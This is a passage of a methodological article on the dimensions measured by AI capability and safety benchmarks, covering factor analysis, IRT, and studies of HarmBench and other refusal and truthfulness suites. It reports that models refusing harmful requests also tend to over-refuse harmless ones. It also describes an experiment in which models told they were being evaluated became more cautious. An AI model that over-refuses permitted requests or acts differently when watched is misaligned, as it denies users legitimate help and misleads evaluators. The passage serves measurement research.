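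Choosing among such solutions is called rotation. Analysts usually prefer the solution in which each test loads on as few factors as possible, here the first one. Oblimin, the rotation that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, also allows the factors to correlate.

Finally, the analyst names each factor by looking at the tests that load on it. The mathematics doesn't determine the name. If the same AI judge scored all three refusal tests, their shared factor could partly reflect the judge's leniency, and the analyst couldn't tell this from the loadings.

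### How the leading dimension changes

Principal components show how shortening the suite affects the five tests. For a group of k tests that all correlate at r with one another and at zero with everything else, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r. This is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 for the three refusal tests and 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 for the two truthfulness tests. The five tests have a total variance of 5, so the refusal dimension accounts for 52% of it and the truthfulness dimension for 32%. Dropping two of the refusal tests reduces the total variance to 3, of which the truthfulness dimension accounts for 53% and the remaining refusal test for 33%.

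| Tests | Pool of models | Refusal eigenvalue | Truthfulness eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three refusal, two truthfulness | Original | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| One refusal, two truthfulness | Original | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Three refusal, two truthfulness | Models similar in refusal | 1.57 | 1.6 |

Truthfulness becomes the leading dimension, though no model has changed. In factor analysis proper, refusal would not appear as a factor, because the one remaining refusal test has no other test to share variance with.

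This matters to anyone who summarizes a suite by its leading component. If training raises a model's score on every refusal test by one standard deviation and leaves truthfulness unchanged, the gain along that component is 1.07 standard deviations when the suite includes all five tests and zero when it includes only three.

The last row of the table keeps all five tests but changes the pool of models. Two refusal tests have a correlation of 0.8 if 80% of the variance on each comes from a shared tendency to refuse and 20% is specific to the test. If the variance of that tendency were only a tenth as large, perhaps because every model in the pool had gone through similar safety training, the correlation would fall to 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29. The eigenvalue of the refusal factor would then be 1.57, slightly below that of the truthfulness factor. "Refusal is the main dimension of safety" is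 therefore a claim about a particular set of tests and pool of models, not about any single model.

### Confirmatory analysis and multidimensional IRT

In the exploratory methods described so far, the analyst infers the factors from the correlations. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides in advance which tests or items depend on which factors, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks how well the resulting structure fits the data. A poor fit is evidence against the proposed structure, but analysts can only compare structures they have thought of.

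Multidimensional IRT applies the same idea to single items. Each model has several abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and each item has a separate discrimination for each ability:

P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d)

The discriminations serve as factor loadings, and d sets the item's overall difficulty. A model that is weak in one ability can make up for it with strength in another. The analyst estimates all the discriminations in an exploratory version, but sets some of them to zero beforehand in a confirmatory version.

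If training changes the abilities by Δθ₁ and Δθ₂, the log-odds of passing an item change by a₁Δθ₁ + a₂Δθ₂. Suppose θ₁ is a tendency to refuse harmful requests and θ₂ is a tendency to help with harmless ones, and training raises θ₁ by 1 and lowers θ₂ by 0.5. The log-odds rise by 1 on an item that depends only on θ₁, with a₁ = 1, and fall by 0.5 on an item that depends only on θ₂, with a₂ = 1. They don't change on an item with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2. With two abilities, changing the items can therefore shrink a measured gain or turn it into a loss.

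A common compromise is the bifactor model, in which every item depends on one general ability and one narrower ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used a variant with a general ability and several others that any item could draw on. The study tested 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks, and measured how well a new model's answers to a few items predicted its accuracy on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted. The average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 adaptively chosen items, which was better than with a single ability, but it was still above 5 points after 128 items. A small number of shared abilities therefore seem to predict a model's scores fairly well, but errors of this size are too large for studying a gain of three or four points.

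### Six structures for one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied confirmatory analysis to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. The leaderboard covers six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge), GPQA (hard science), MATH (competition mathematics), BBH (a mixture of difficult tasks), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Fitting all of the more than 20,000 items at once was impractical, so the researchers drew small random sets of items from each benchmark 400 times and fitted six competing structures to each draw.

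The table gives median results over the draws. The last column is the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for predicting responses that were held out when fitting the model.

| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | CFI | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| General factor | One ability behind everything | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | One ability per benchmark, each depending on a general ability | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
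| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus an uncorrelated one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The model with independent factors fits far worse than the others. The benchmarks have a lot in common, so a leaderboard that presents six scores as six separate skills is misleading. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model, which fits fairly well without losing predictive accuracy, but no model reaches the conventional CFI cutoff of 0.95. They reply that such cutoffs come from studies with a few hundred test-takers and fewer than 30 items. That is a fair objection to the cutoffs, but it doesn't show that the bifactor model is right. The bifactor model also predicts barely better than the one with independent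 factors.

They shuffled the items among the benchmarks and refitted the structures. If the benchmark labels carried most of the information, the fit should have become much worse. The CFI fell by 0.23 for independent factors but by only 0.05 for the bifactor structure. A general factor plus six arbitrary groups of items therefore fits almost as well as a general factor plus the six real benchmarks.

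The abilities specific to each benchmark were also hard to measure. In held-out data, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, and the factors for IFEval and MATH had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62. The factors for the other four benchmarks, including GPQA, had reliabilities between 0.25 and 0.29, at least with the small item sets in this analysis. A claim that training improved "reasoning beyond general ability" on GPQA would therefore depend on an unreliable factor.

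Even so, some links to training were strong. Models that used a chat template, a standard format for conversations that usually goes with instruction training, scored 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 units lower on the MuSR factor than models without one, after adjustment for size and other recorded features. The IFEval result was very stable across sets of items (0.99 on the researchers' reliability scale), but the MuSR result was much less stable (0.47). Different people built the models, so these comparisons don't prove that instruction training damages story reasoning. If it does, the same training would raise scores on a suite weighted towards IFEval and lower them on a suite weighted towards MuSR.

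Hardy and colleagues also looked for pairs of items that remained correlated after they accounted for the factors. They found such pairs under all six structures, which violates IRT's assumption of local independence. Every structure also underestimated how strongly items in different benchmarks were related. A shared influence, such as a model's ability to produce the required answer format, could cause this.

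### Where the variance comes from

Factor analysis groups tests whose scores are correlated, while generalizability theory divides the variance of scores by source. The analyst labels each score with the conditions that produced it, called facets, and estimates how much variance comes from each facet and from each combination of facets, called an interaction. If one developer's models do better on every benchmark, the variance comes from the developer facet, but if they do better only on mathematics, it comes from the interaction of developer and benchmark.

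Hardy and colleagues used four facets: benchmark, architecture, contributor and deployment type. Contributor is the account that submitted the model, and it also includes some information on whether the model was still available. Deployment type includes the kind of tuning.

| Source | Share of score variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
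| Benchmark × deployment type | 4.9% |
| Benchmark × contributor | 3.7% |
| Benchmark × architecture | 2.9% |
| Other interactions | 15.8% |
| Residual | 15.0% |

The benchmark share mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others for all models, which doesn't affect how the models rank. Excluding it raises the contributor share to about 15%. Contributors differ in many ways, including training data and computing budget, so this doesn't mean that one person's models would lose their advantage under someone else's account.

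Results depend on the choice of tests because of the interactions with benchmark. For deployment type, the interaction is more than twice as large as the main effect. How a model was tuned apparently has more to do with which benchmarks it does well on than with its overall score, so a measured gain changes with the items.

The choice of summary also affected which models ranked highest. When the researchers ranked models by the general factor, adjusted for noise from the other sources, the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues attribute such changes to noise in the leaderboard, but some of the difference must have another cause, because the leaderboard average includes skills specific to one benchmark and the general factor does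 not.

### One ability or two in MMLU

A single benchmark can also measure more than one ability. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, examined the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 MMLU items. They used the benchmark designers' division of its 57 subjects into 19 STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and 38 others, so they could not adjust the boundary to suit the results. They then fitted a confirmatory model with one ability for each group of subjects.

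The two abilities correlated at 0.965. A check that didn't rely on the IRT model, using test halves of equal length and correcting for their unreliability, gave 0.977. Assuming two abilities also predicted held-out answers better than assuming one. The improvement was far too consistent to be due to chance, but it was tiny. Across about 700,000 held-out answers, it raised the probability given to a typical answer by about 0.03%. The two abilities in MMLU can therefore be distinguished with a large enough sample, but for most of these AI models a single score loses very little information.

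Paquin and Jain go further and argue that MMLU mainly measures fact retrieval rather than reasoning, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It rests partly on nine features of each question's wording, such as how many names it contains, which together explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty across the benchmark. They tested whether these features affected difficulty differently in STEM and other subjects. In their strictest test, which allowed for the similarity of items within a subject, the overall difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.060), and only the effect of name density differed clearly on its own.

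Paquin and Jain also considered a developer who picks the 50 best models by total score for scientific work. Of these, 22% were not among the 50 best on the STEM items. When they drew 19 subjects at random instead, the figure was 22.4%, so the STEM result is weak evidence that the STEM items measure a separate ability. Both results show how much a shortlist can change with the choice of subjects, even when the abilities correlate almost perfectly.

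We also can't infer from a correlation of 0.965 across models how training will change one model. Large models tend to be better than small ones at both physics and history, which raises the correlation. A developer who trains a model only on physics problems may raise its physics score without raising its history score. Most of the 1,000 models had nearly equal standing on the two abilities, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations higher on STEM than on the other ability. To find out whether two abilities change together during training, researchers have to test the same models before and after it.

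### Dropping items by their loadings

An analyst can use factor analysis to shorten a test by keeping the items with the highest loadings on the main factors and dropping the rest, on the assumption that items with low loadings are mostly noise. Short tests like metabench keep only a few per cent of a leaderboard's items, which requires some such measure of each item's usefulness.

Suppose a suite has 96 refusal items and 4 truthfulness items. Items of the same kind correlate at 0.2, and items of different kinds don't correlate. The formula for the five tests gives refusal an eigenvalue of 1 + 95 × 0.2 = 20 and truthfulness an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Items correlate equally strongly within each kind, so truthfulness has a smaller eigenvalue only because it has fewer items.

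In a pool of 170 models, chance correlations would inflate the second eigenvalue to around 2.5, but the second eigenvalue in random data of this size is about 2.9. Parallel analysis would therefore keep one factor. The four truthfulness items would load close to zero on it, so they would look like noise and be removed first. If training had raised scores by 10 points on every refusal item and lowered them by 25 on every truthfulness item, the full suite would show an average gain of 8.6 points. The shortened suite would show a gain of 10, and its users could not detect the drop in truthfulness.

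More sophisticated selection rules can have the same tendency. The rule that worked best for Krumdick and colleagues picks the items that most reduce uncertainty about performance on a target set. It adds up the loadings of all the target items, so an ability that only a few of them require has little effect on which items it picks.

An analyst can protect a small group of items by reserving places for each factor, but only if the analysis has found that group's factor. The analyst can also delete near-duplicates, which are items that correlate strongly with one already chosen. This shrinks the largest groups first and keeps isolated items, including any that are isolated because their answer key is wrong.

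### Related models in the pool

All these methods treat models as independent test-takers, but many AI models are closely related. Hardy and colleagues describe the leaderboard's entries as largely fine-tuned versions, mergers and compressed copies of a few base models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included 869 distinct ones, which fell into 50 combinations of family and size. If those groups were equally large and scores within a group correlated at 0.5, the 1,000 models would give an average about as precise as one from 95 unrelated models.

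Related models can also create a factor. Suppose half the pool belongs to one family. Models in that family pass each of 50 items 90% of the time, and the other models pass each item 50% of the time. Within each half, the items are uncorrelated. Across the whole pool, every pair of items correlates at about 0.19, which gives a leading eigenvalue of about 10. Parallel analysis wouldn't remove this factor, since the correlations in the pool are real. The factor might reflect a skill the family has, or just a habit picked up from shared training data.

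Families do seem to share tendencies of this kind. When Paquin and Jain matched models on ability and compared other families with Llama, they found moderate or large differential item functioning on 30% of MMLU items for Yi, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. Grouping models by developer will miss some relationships, because distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can pass tendencies from one company's model to a competitor's.

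Krumdick and colleagues chose 65 models from 26 organizations, partly to avoid the many near-copies on the leaderboard, but this left them with a small sample. Hardy and colleagues kept the near-copies and added a term to their final statistical model for what each contributor's submissions have in common. Neither approach provides thousands of independent models, because developers haven't built that many.

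Splitting a pool of models at random can hide how much estimates of item difficulty depend on which models are in the pool, because related models end up in both halves. When Paquin and Jain estimated item difficulties separately in two random halves of their pool, the estimates correlated at 0.992. Estimates from 99 older models and 606 recent ones correlated at only 0.832. The small size of the older group explains little of this drop, since the correlation could still have reached about 0.967 with a group that small.

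## What the items in safety benchmarks measure

Between August and October 2026, three groups of researchers used factor analysis and multidimensional IRT to study safety benchmarks. All three found that models differ along more than one dimension, so two models with the same average score can behave quite differently. However, the groups found different dimensions. Their choice of tests and models explains much of the disagreement, and how they scored the answers may explain some of it too.

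### Strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in their eight benchmarks that together explained 77% of the variance between models. They named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, based on which benchmarks loaded on each.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
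| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
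| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.89 between the abilities estimated from them. OR-Bench-Hard, which models pass by answering harmless requests, belongs to the same factor but with the opposite sign. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench lie between −0.67 and −0.77. In this pool, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, perhaps because they were more willing to refuse anything that looked suspicious.

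Squaring those correlations shows that each refusal benchmark alone accounts for 45% to 59% of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard ability. That leaves room for models to differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. As with MMLU, correlations across models don't show how training would change any one model.

Five of the eight benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and only one tests over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a plain average therefore counts refusal several times, and that a model can raise its average by refusing more of everything. Benchmarks that reward opposite behavior also partly cancel out in the average. The three correlations between HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard average −0.18. If we reverse OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing a harmless request counts as a pass, they average +0.78. Combining the benchmarks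 this way measures strictness much more consistently, but it would make a bad safety score because a model that refused everything would score highest.

Strictness is also easy to change without training. In another experiment, the researchers added a system prompt that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models' estimated ability on HarmBench's direct requests rose by a median of 1.69 units. The experiment covered only HarmBench, so it doesn't show how many more harmless requests the models would refuse with the same prompt.

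The name "truthfulness" fits TruthfulQA, but the other benchmark on that factor, Do-Not-Answer, consists of requests that a model should refuse. Abilities on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.52. The truthfulness factor has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), but refusing and telling the truth may still be related, since AHB, one of the strictness benchmarks, correlates with TruthfulQA at −0.56. In a post about the paper, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that they "eyeballed carefully" the loadings behind the names, and that the names could use more validation.

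The number of factors is uncertain too. As a check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multidimensional IRT directly to 5,055 items, without assuming that each benchmark measures a single factor. They estimated the item parameters from some of the AI models and tested them on the rest. Their results imply that the geometric mean probability of the held-out answers was 66.0% with one factor, 67.4% with two, 68.1% with three and 68.4% with four. Two factors gave the best BIC. The researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and say that their data don't clearly favor two or three.

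### Safety and reasoning

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analyzed the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks measure general reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety suite for Ai2's own Olmo 3 models. The researchers fitted a multidimensional IRT model without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. They found two main dimensions, which they named general reasoning and safety, and found the same two each time they repeated the analysis from scratch. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of the fitting procedure, but the repeated analyses don't show that other benchmarks or models would produce the same dimensions.

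The table gives the correlation between models' scores on some of the benchmarks and their estimated position on each dimension.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | "Safety" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | −0.06 |
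| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The minus signs in the last column probably mean that the safety axis came out reversed, with unsafe models at the top. Ai2 writes that strong performance on jailbreak tests went with safety, yet all the jailbreak tests have large negative correlations with the safety dimension. The direction of an axis is arbitrary in multidimensional IRT. If we change the sign of every model's ability and every item's discrimination on one dimension, their products stay the same, and so do the predicted answers.

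Another possibility is that the table lists jailbreak scores as rates of harmful compliance. That seems less likely, because ToxiGen also has a negative correlation, and Ai2 treats an average score of 92% on that benchmark as a sign of saturation. Ai2 doesn't explain the signs. The strength of each relationship is the same either way, but the direction matters for a benchmark like MATH. Taken at face value, the −0.41 would mean that models that were better at mathematics tended to be somewhat less safe, but if the axis is reversed, they tended to be somewhat safer.

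BBQ and WMDP are both in the safety suite, but their scores depend mostly on reasoning ability. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. A model can fail its item about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber through age bias or by losing track of who is who. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Ai2 counted refusing or not knowing the answer as a pass, so a weak model can score very well. As models get better at reasoning, their BBQ scores tend to rise and their WMDP scores tend to fall, so the effect on the suite's average depends partly on how many items the suite takes from each.

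*Safetywashing* (2024) warned that many safety benchmarks might simply track general capabilities and training compute, so researchers could mistake ordinary progress in AI for progress in safety. BenchMIRT's results suggest that this concern applies strongly to BBQ but much less to jailbreak tests such as StrongReject, whose correlation with reasoning is only −0.16.

Some benchmarks also mix different kinds of items. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts, which follow the safety dimension, and 250 harmless ones, which align more with the reasoning dimension. XSTest, split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, correlates moderately with both dimensions. HarmBench includes direct requests for harmful help, requests with some context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text such as song lyrics. The direct and contextual items follow the safety dimension closely, but the copyright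 items align with it much less.

These correlations are partly circular, because Ai2 estimated each model's position on the two dimensions from the same items that make up the benchmark scores. A better test is to predict answers that weren't used in the fitting. BenchMIRT predicted 79% of these correctly, against 70% for a simpler method that assumed a model would do as well on each item as on the benchmark as a whole. But the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on randomly held-out items, which are a mixture of different kinds. An average can summarize performance on such a mixture well even when it's a bad guide to performance on any one kind of item.

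### Inside HarmBench

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether a single benchmark measures one thing. They used the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a public suite of five benchmarks run by Stanford researchers. Four of the five could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. But on three of these, Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, the average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, separated the models well enough to analyse.

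The saturated benchmarks may still be useful for weaker models, but they dilute differences on HarmBench in HELM Safety's overall score. If all five benchmarks count equally, a 10-point change on HarmBench changes the overall score by only 2 points. Spagliardi and colleagues also call ceiling effects in safety benchmarks substantial, and argue that the benchmarks target different kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence.

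In HELM Safety, two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judge each answer on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. This left 398 usable HarmBench items: 199 direct requests (which HarmBench calls "standard"), 99 contextual items and 100 about copyright. The researchers hid 20% of the answers, fitted several IRT models to the rest, and measured how well each model predicted the hidden answers. They repeated this with five different splits.

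They compared the predictions by log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the IRT model assigned to the actual result. A lower log-loss means better predictions. The last column of the table converts log-loss to a typical probability.

| IRT model | Dimensions | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability, 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One ability, one-parameter | 1 | 0.330 | 71.9% |
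| One ability, three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Exploratory 2PL | 2 | 0.287 | 75.1% |
| Exploratory 2PL | 10 | 0.284 | 75.3% |
| One ability per item type, one-parameter | 3 | 0.263 | 76.9% |
| One ability per item type, 2PL | 3 | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| One ability per harm domain, 2PL | 7 | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The best model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322. A model with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright items reduced this to 0.258 and did better in all five splits. Grouping the items by seven areas of harm, such as cybercrime and misinformation, added very little. The exploratory models, which had no information about item types, improved sharply from one dimension to two and then hardly at all. They did worse than the model with the three predefined types, probably because 81 AI models are too few to estimate so many extra parameters.

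The first row of the table is suspicious because the published AIC values imply that the 2PL fit the training data much worse than the one-parameter model. The one-parameter model is a special case of the 2PL, so a properly fitted 2PL should do at least as well on that data. The fitting procedure evidently missed much better parameter values, so the 0.470 isn't evidence against a single ability, and Stewart and colleagues were right not to use it for their main comparison. The cleanest comparison is probably between the one-parameter versions, where separating the item types reduced the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

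Copyright items account for much of this improvement. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while the copyright ability correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's answer to a copyright request depends largely on whether it memorized the text in training, since a model can't reproduce lyrics it doesn't remember, however willing it is. Using a different pool of models, Ai2 also found that the copyright items differed from the others, which makes this the best-supported finding about HarmBench's structure.

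After removing the copyright items, Stewart and colleagues compared a model with a single ability to one with separate abilities for direct and contextual requests. The two-ability model still predicted better in every split, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability given to the observed outcome from 74.6% to 75.7%. The one-ability model was again a 2PL, which had fitted the full benchmark badly, so some of this small advantage could come from poor fitting rather than a real difference between direct and contextual requests.

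When Paquin and Jain split MMLU into two abilities, the probability of a typical answer rose by about 0.03% of its previous value. On HarmBench, separating the three item types raised it by 6.6%, and separating direct from contextual requests raised it by 1.5%. A single score therefore loses far more information on HarmBench than on MMLU, mostly because of the copyright items.

### Comparing developers item by item

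If HarmBench measured only a tendency to refuse, its items should show no differential item functioning (DIF) between developers. Stewart and colleagues tested this with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. Their main method, Mantel–Haenszel, sorts the models into three bands of similar ability and compares the developers within each band. Suppose that in one band A OpenAI models pass an item and B fail it, while C Anthropic models pass and D fail. If N is the number of models in the band, the combined odds ratio over all the bands is

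α = sum of (A × D / N) / sum of (B × C / N)

An α of 1 means no difference. If there were only one band, and 8 of 10 OpenAI models and 2 of 5 Anthropic models passed, α would be (8 × 3)/(2 × 2) = 6.

With so few models, large ratios can easily arise by chance. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 response matrices with no DIF and recorded the most extreme ratio for any item in each one. They flagged a real item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of these. When they matched the models on a single HarmBench ability, they flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they scored direct, contextual and copyright items separately and matched on the relevant ability, only one flag remained, on a contextual item. A second method, based on logistic regression, flagged 17 items with the single ability and 2 with the separate abilities.

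An invented example shows how a combined score can produce such flags. Suppose one developer's models pass 90% of the direct and contextual items but only 50% of the copyright items, and another developer's models pass 80% of everything. Both pass about 80% of HarmBench, so if we match models on their overall score, we compare these two groups and find a 30-point gap on the copyright items. If we match on copyright ability instead, we compare models that do equally well on those items, and the gap disappears.

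But matching on copyright ability can also hide a real difference between the developers, because it treats part of that difference as a difference in ability. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the developers' models behave alike. Some smaller differences remained. With a looser cutoff, set separately for each item, the number of flagged items fell from 94 to 50, but chance alone would produce about 20. When the researchers grouped items by area of harm, two cybercrime items stayed flagged even under the strict cutoff. Models from the same developer are also not independent.

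Differential item functioning (DIF) measures whether models from two groups perform differently on an item when their estimated ability is the same, so it doesn't show which group is safer overall. Models available only through their developers passed 77.6% of HarmBench items and open-weight models passed 50.7%, yet no item was flagged in that comparison under the strict cutoff, because the gap was spread over the items roughly as expected from the difference in estimated ability.

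### Why the dimensions differ

The choice of tests limits which dimensions an analysis can find. Ai2 found a reasoning dimension in a collection with six reasoning benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used no reasoning benchmarks, so reasoning could appear only through its effects on safety test scores. They did include TruthfulQA, which Ai2 did not. Stewart and colleagues studied a single benchmark, in which neither reasoning nor truthfulness was likely to appear as a separate dimension.

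In their main analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced each benchmark to one estimated ability before looking for factors, so that analysis couldn't reveal any divisions inside HarmBench. They also seem to have left out the copyright items, because they kept 296 HarmBench items and Stewart and colleagues' data contains 298 direct and contextual items. If they did leave out the copyright items, their item-level check couldn't have found the copyright dimension either.

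Some of the disagreement may be only about names, because HarmBench is closely tied both to what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness and to what Ai2 calls safety. The two groups' results on over-refusal are harder to reconcile. OR-Bench-Hard had a strong negative correlation with strictness, while WildJailbreak's harmless prompts were tied more to reasoning. The WildJailbreak result may arise because most of Ai2's models were willing to answer the prompts. The remaining differences would then depend more on whether a model understood the prompt than on how readily it refused.

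The studies also used different pools of models. Ai2's 100 models were all open-weight and released by March 2025. The factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues covered 134 models, including proprietary ones and some from 2026. The newest models in Stewart and colleagues' pool were from late 2025. A benchmark that separates the models in an older, more varied pool may be saturated in a newer one, so the leading dimensions can differ.

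Scoring also affects what the items measure. Under Stewart and colleagues' strict rule, an answer that one judge marks slightly below perfect counts as the same failure as a complete set of instructions for a crime. A more lenient cutoff would change the response matrix and could change its dimensions. Stewart and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier. According to *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how severe a failure is.

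Results can depend on the fitting procedure even when the tests, models and scoring are fixed. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that standard IRT methods assume. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* fitted two-dimensional IRT models to 15 small capability benchmarks and used a statistic called R-hat to check whether separate runs of the fitting procedure agreed. R-hat should be very close to 1, but its largest value was at least 1.48 on 14 of the 15 benchmarks. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because two runs can find the same axis but point it in opposite directions. Still, a dimension found in a single fit to a small pool of items should be interpreted with caution.

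### A factor that may come from the scoring

The two benchmarks that make up the contextual-harm factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are also the only two in the suite that use string matching. This method typically searches an answer for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the answer as a refusal if it finds one. It could easily count "I cannot diagnose you, but here is the dose" as a refusal even though the model has helped, and miss a refusal worded as "Let's talk about something else."

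A model that habitually words its answers in one of these ways will score too high on both benchmarks or too low on both. Across many models, such habits would make the two benchmarks correlate more strongly than their content justifies, and the extra correlation would appear as a factor in a factor analysis. Psychologists call the general problem method variance.

This explanation is an inference from the list of scoring methods, and nobody appears to have tested it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recognize that judges are imperfect but don't discuss string matching as a possible source of the third factor.

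Some facts fit the inference well. "Contextual harm" is an odd description of AdvBench, which consists of harmful requests and which the researchers' own table lists as a test of refusal, along with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The abilities measured with AdvBench correlate at 0.58 with those measured with Health-ORSC, although AdvBench covers general misuse and Health-ORSC covers health. The contextual-harm factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65, so strictness accounts for about 42% of the factor's variance (0.65 squared). Habits of wording could explain part of the rest.

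The match between scoring method and factor could still be a coincidence. Two of the three factors consist of two benchmarks each, so a pair picked at random from the eight benchmarks has a 2 in 28, or 1 in 14, chance of matching one of them. The benchmarks may also share content that their labels don't capture. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that AdvBench and Health-ORSC lack the strong trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard that the strictness benchmarks show. This could be due to a separate sensitivity to harm, or to string matching, because errors in recognizing refusals would weaken the correlation with any other test of refusal.

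Scoring affects how stable the results are. When the researchers sent the same items to the same models again, a median of 2.8% of the results changed on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA's scoring program compares each answer with reference answers and applies a threshold, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail. These random changes weaken correlations between benchmarks, unlike method variance, which is a consistent bias that can create them.

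Testing the inference would be fairly easy, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their data. A language-model judge could rescore the saved answers to AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and string matching could rescore the saved answers to HarmBench. If AdvBench then grouped with the strictness benchmarks, the third factor would have come at least partly from the scoring. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC still grouped together under both scoring methods, there would be much stronger evidence of a real difference in how models handle harm.

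## Short tests: what a subset preserves and what it loses

Running a single model through HELM takes over 4,000 hours of GPU time, or more than $10,000 in fees, according to figures cited in *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). Developers may also test a model dozens of times while training it. Researchers have therefore looked for short tests, or small subsets of a benchmark that can stand in for the whole.

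A short test might preserve a model's score on the full benchmark, the ranking of several models, or one model's gain from training. It can preserve the first two well and the third poorly. Nearly all the published evidence is about scores and rankings.

### Random samples and anchor items

The simplest method is to draw items at random and average the results. If a model passes 65% of a large benchmark, its score on 100 random items has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Stratified sampling takes equal numbers of items from each subject, so the sample can't include too many from an easy subject by chance. If the model passes 90% of the items in one half of the benchmark and 40% in the other, taking 50 from each half reduces the standard error to 4.1 points.

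Maia Polo and colleagues tried to do better by using the results of models already tested on the whole benchmark. They describe each item by its list of passes and fails across those models, then use k-means, a standard algorithm, to group items with similar lists into clusters. The item closest to the centre of each cluster becomes its anchor. A new model answers only the anchors, and each anchor is weighted by the size of its cluster. If three anchors stand for 50%, 30% and 20% of the items, a model that passes only the first and third gets an estimated score of 70%.

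This works only if a new model performs similarly on the items in a cluster, as the earlier models did. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that this pattern may not hold for a model that specializes in one field, or may change over time. Their second version clusters items by estimated IRT parameters instead, which they expect to be more stable.

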